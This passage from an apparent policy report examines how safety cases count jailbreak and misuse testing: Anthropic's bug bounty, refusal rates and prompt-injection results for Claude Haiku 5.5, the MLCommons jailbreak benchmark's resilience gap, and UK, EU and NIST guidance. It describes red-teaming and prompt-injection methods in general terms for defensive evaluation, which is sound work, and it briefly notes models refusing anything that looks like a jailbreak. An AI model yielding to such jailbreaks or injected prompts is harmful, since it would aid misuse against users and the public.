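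Anthropic's bug bounty gives testers much less. Anthropic said in February that they sign a confidentiality agreement, use free accounts and try to get informative answers to eight biological questions. An automated system grades the answers. An average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. The bounty provides good evidence about how often capable outsiders find jailbreaks through queries, although eight fixed questions can't represent a whole weapons project. Anthropic also watches black markets for signs that a universal jailbreak is worth more than the bounty, because its finder would then have a reason to sell it elsewhere. By August, Anthropic aimed to have an internal red team that was better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined.

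Some published tests leave out the product's safeguards. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) gives results for Claude Haiku 5.5 working as an agent, mostly without the extra protections in Anthropic's products. The model refused 84.3 per cent of harmful coding requests, compared with 66.6 per cent for Haiku 4.5. These figures show that refusal training has improved, but a safety case can't rely on them to establish how often the full product would help with such requests.

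The same page describes an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan trained on earlier Claude models to carry out prompt injection. Fewer than one in 1,000 of its attempts worked on Haiku 5.5, compared with 58 per cent on Haiku 4.5 in coding tasks. This is encouraging evidence about attacks carried over from older models, but an attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 itself might do better.

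The most restricted test comes from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreak techniques. The imagined attacker sends one prompt, reads one reply and can't adapt. The test uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sends each one both plainly and in disguise. The main result is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe replies:

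gap = safe replies to plain requests − safe replies to jailbreaks.

Maple and colleagues found that unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points under attack, from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, across all the models and the 11 attacks they analysed. For the three smaller models, the average rise was about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have been about half a point safer on average under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised request and a habit of refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. Their automated graders tended to mark safe replies as unsafe.

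A small gap on this test is weak evidence for a safety case. Real attackers can rewrite a failed prompt, continue the conversation or try every technique on the list. If each of the 11 attacks independently produced an unsafe reply 18.65 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 90 per cent. In practice the successes would cluster on the easier requests and models, so the figure would be lower.

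Anyone can download and retrain these eight models, but the benchmark explicitly excludes changes to the weights, so its results can't support a claim that the models are safe to release. They could support a narrower claim about a company that hosts one of them. The results are most useful when a model does badly, because anyone can try a well-known prompt.

| Test | If the testers succeed | If the testers fail |
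|---|---|---|
| Red team with scores, unguarded models and no bans | A weakness exists, but the hours don't measure a customer's effort | Strong evidence that attackers with less access would also struggle |
| Bug bounty with query access | Outsiders with similar skill can find a jailbreak | Moderate evidence about such people, for the questions tested |
| Model tested without its classifiers | Refusal training failed, though the product may still block the answer | The model refuses that attack even if the classifiers are off |
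| Single known prompts | Even an unskilled attacker could succeed | Little evidence about anyone who adapts |

### Official guidance

In its principles for evaluating safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to first state their requirements, which cover the outcomes they want to prevent, the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they make. Developers then describe their safeguards, gather evidence, plan how to keep checking the safeguards after launch and explain why all this is enough. The principles are compatible with any of the ways of counting an attack, as long as the developer states and defends its choice. They don't cover theft, so a developer that follows them still needs a separate argument about the weights.

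The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make their safeguards robust to attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Evaluators' efforts to draw out a model's abilities must at least match those of realistic misusers. This is a minimum, like Clymer and colleagues' rule for red teams, so a test with much more access would also satisfy it. The companies also agree to name the attackers, including insiders, that their security against theft should stop.

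NIST, the American standards agency, covers access in its draft guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1. The second draft, from January 2025, makes preventing theft a separate objective and recommends that developers address misuse risk before deploying a model. It also notes that the form of release matters because developers can't recall released weights. This supports assessing an open release against a longer list of attacks. The draft doesn't quantify how much an attack on a hosted model should count if it requires stolen weights.

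### The rules that documents follow

| Document | How it counts attacks that need more access | Does it state and defend this? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Weights them by likelihood, in words | It gives reasons for each route, but no general rule |
| Anthropic's draft severity scale | Weights them indirectly, mostly through discoverability | It states the scoring, but does not discuss access |
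| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Leaves them out of tests unless attackers will have the access | It states that tests should match expected access |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Handles theft through separate security levels | It states the levels, but not how to add the remaining risk |
| Maple and colleagues' benchmark | Leaves them out | Yes, as a limit on its scope |
| UK AI Security Institute's principles | Lets the developer choose | It asks the developer to state and justify its assumptions |
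| EU Code of Practice | Sets a minimum for testing, and handles theft separately | It states the minimum, but not how to count attacks above it |
| NIST's draft guidance | Handles theft separately | It explains why the form of release matters |

None of these documents gives every attack full weight, as Kerckhoffs's principle would require. Developers come closest when they give red teams unguarded models and classifier scores, but they use the results mainly to find and fix weaknesses. That is a good use of them, and a safety case also needs to state how much weight a successful attack carries until the fix is ready. Anthropic's February report comes closest to doing this, in admitting that fixes were slower than Anthropic had hoped.

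The judgements also go a long time between updates. Anthropic published its two risk reports six months apart. The February report described exempt access as unlikely to help an attacker, even though tens of thousands of contractors had it at the time. Outside readers had no way to correct that assessment until the August report.
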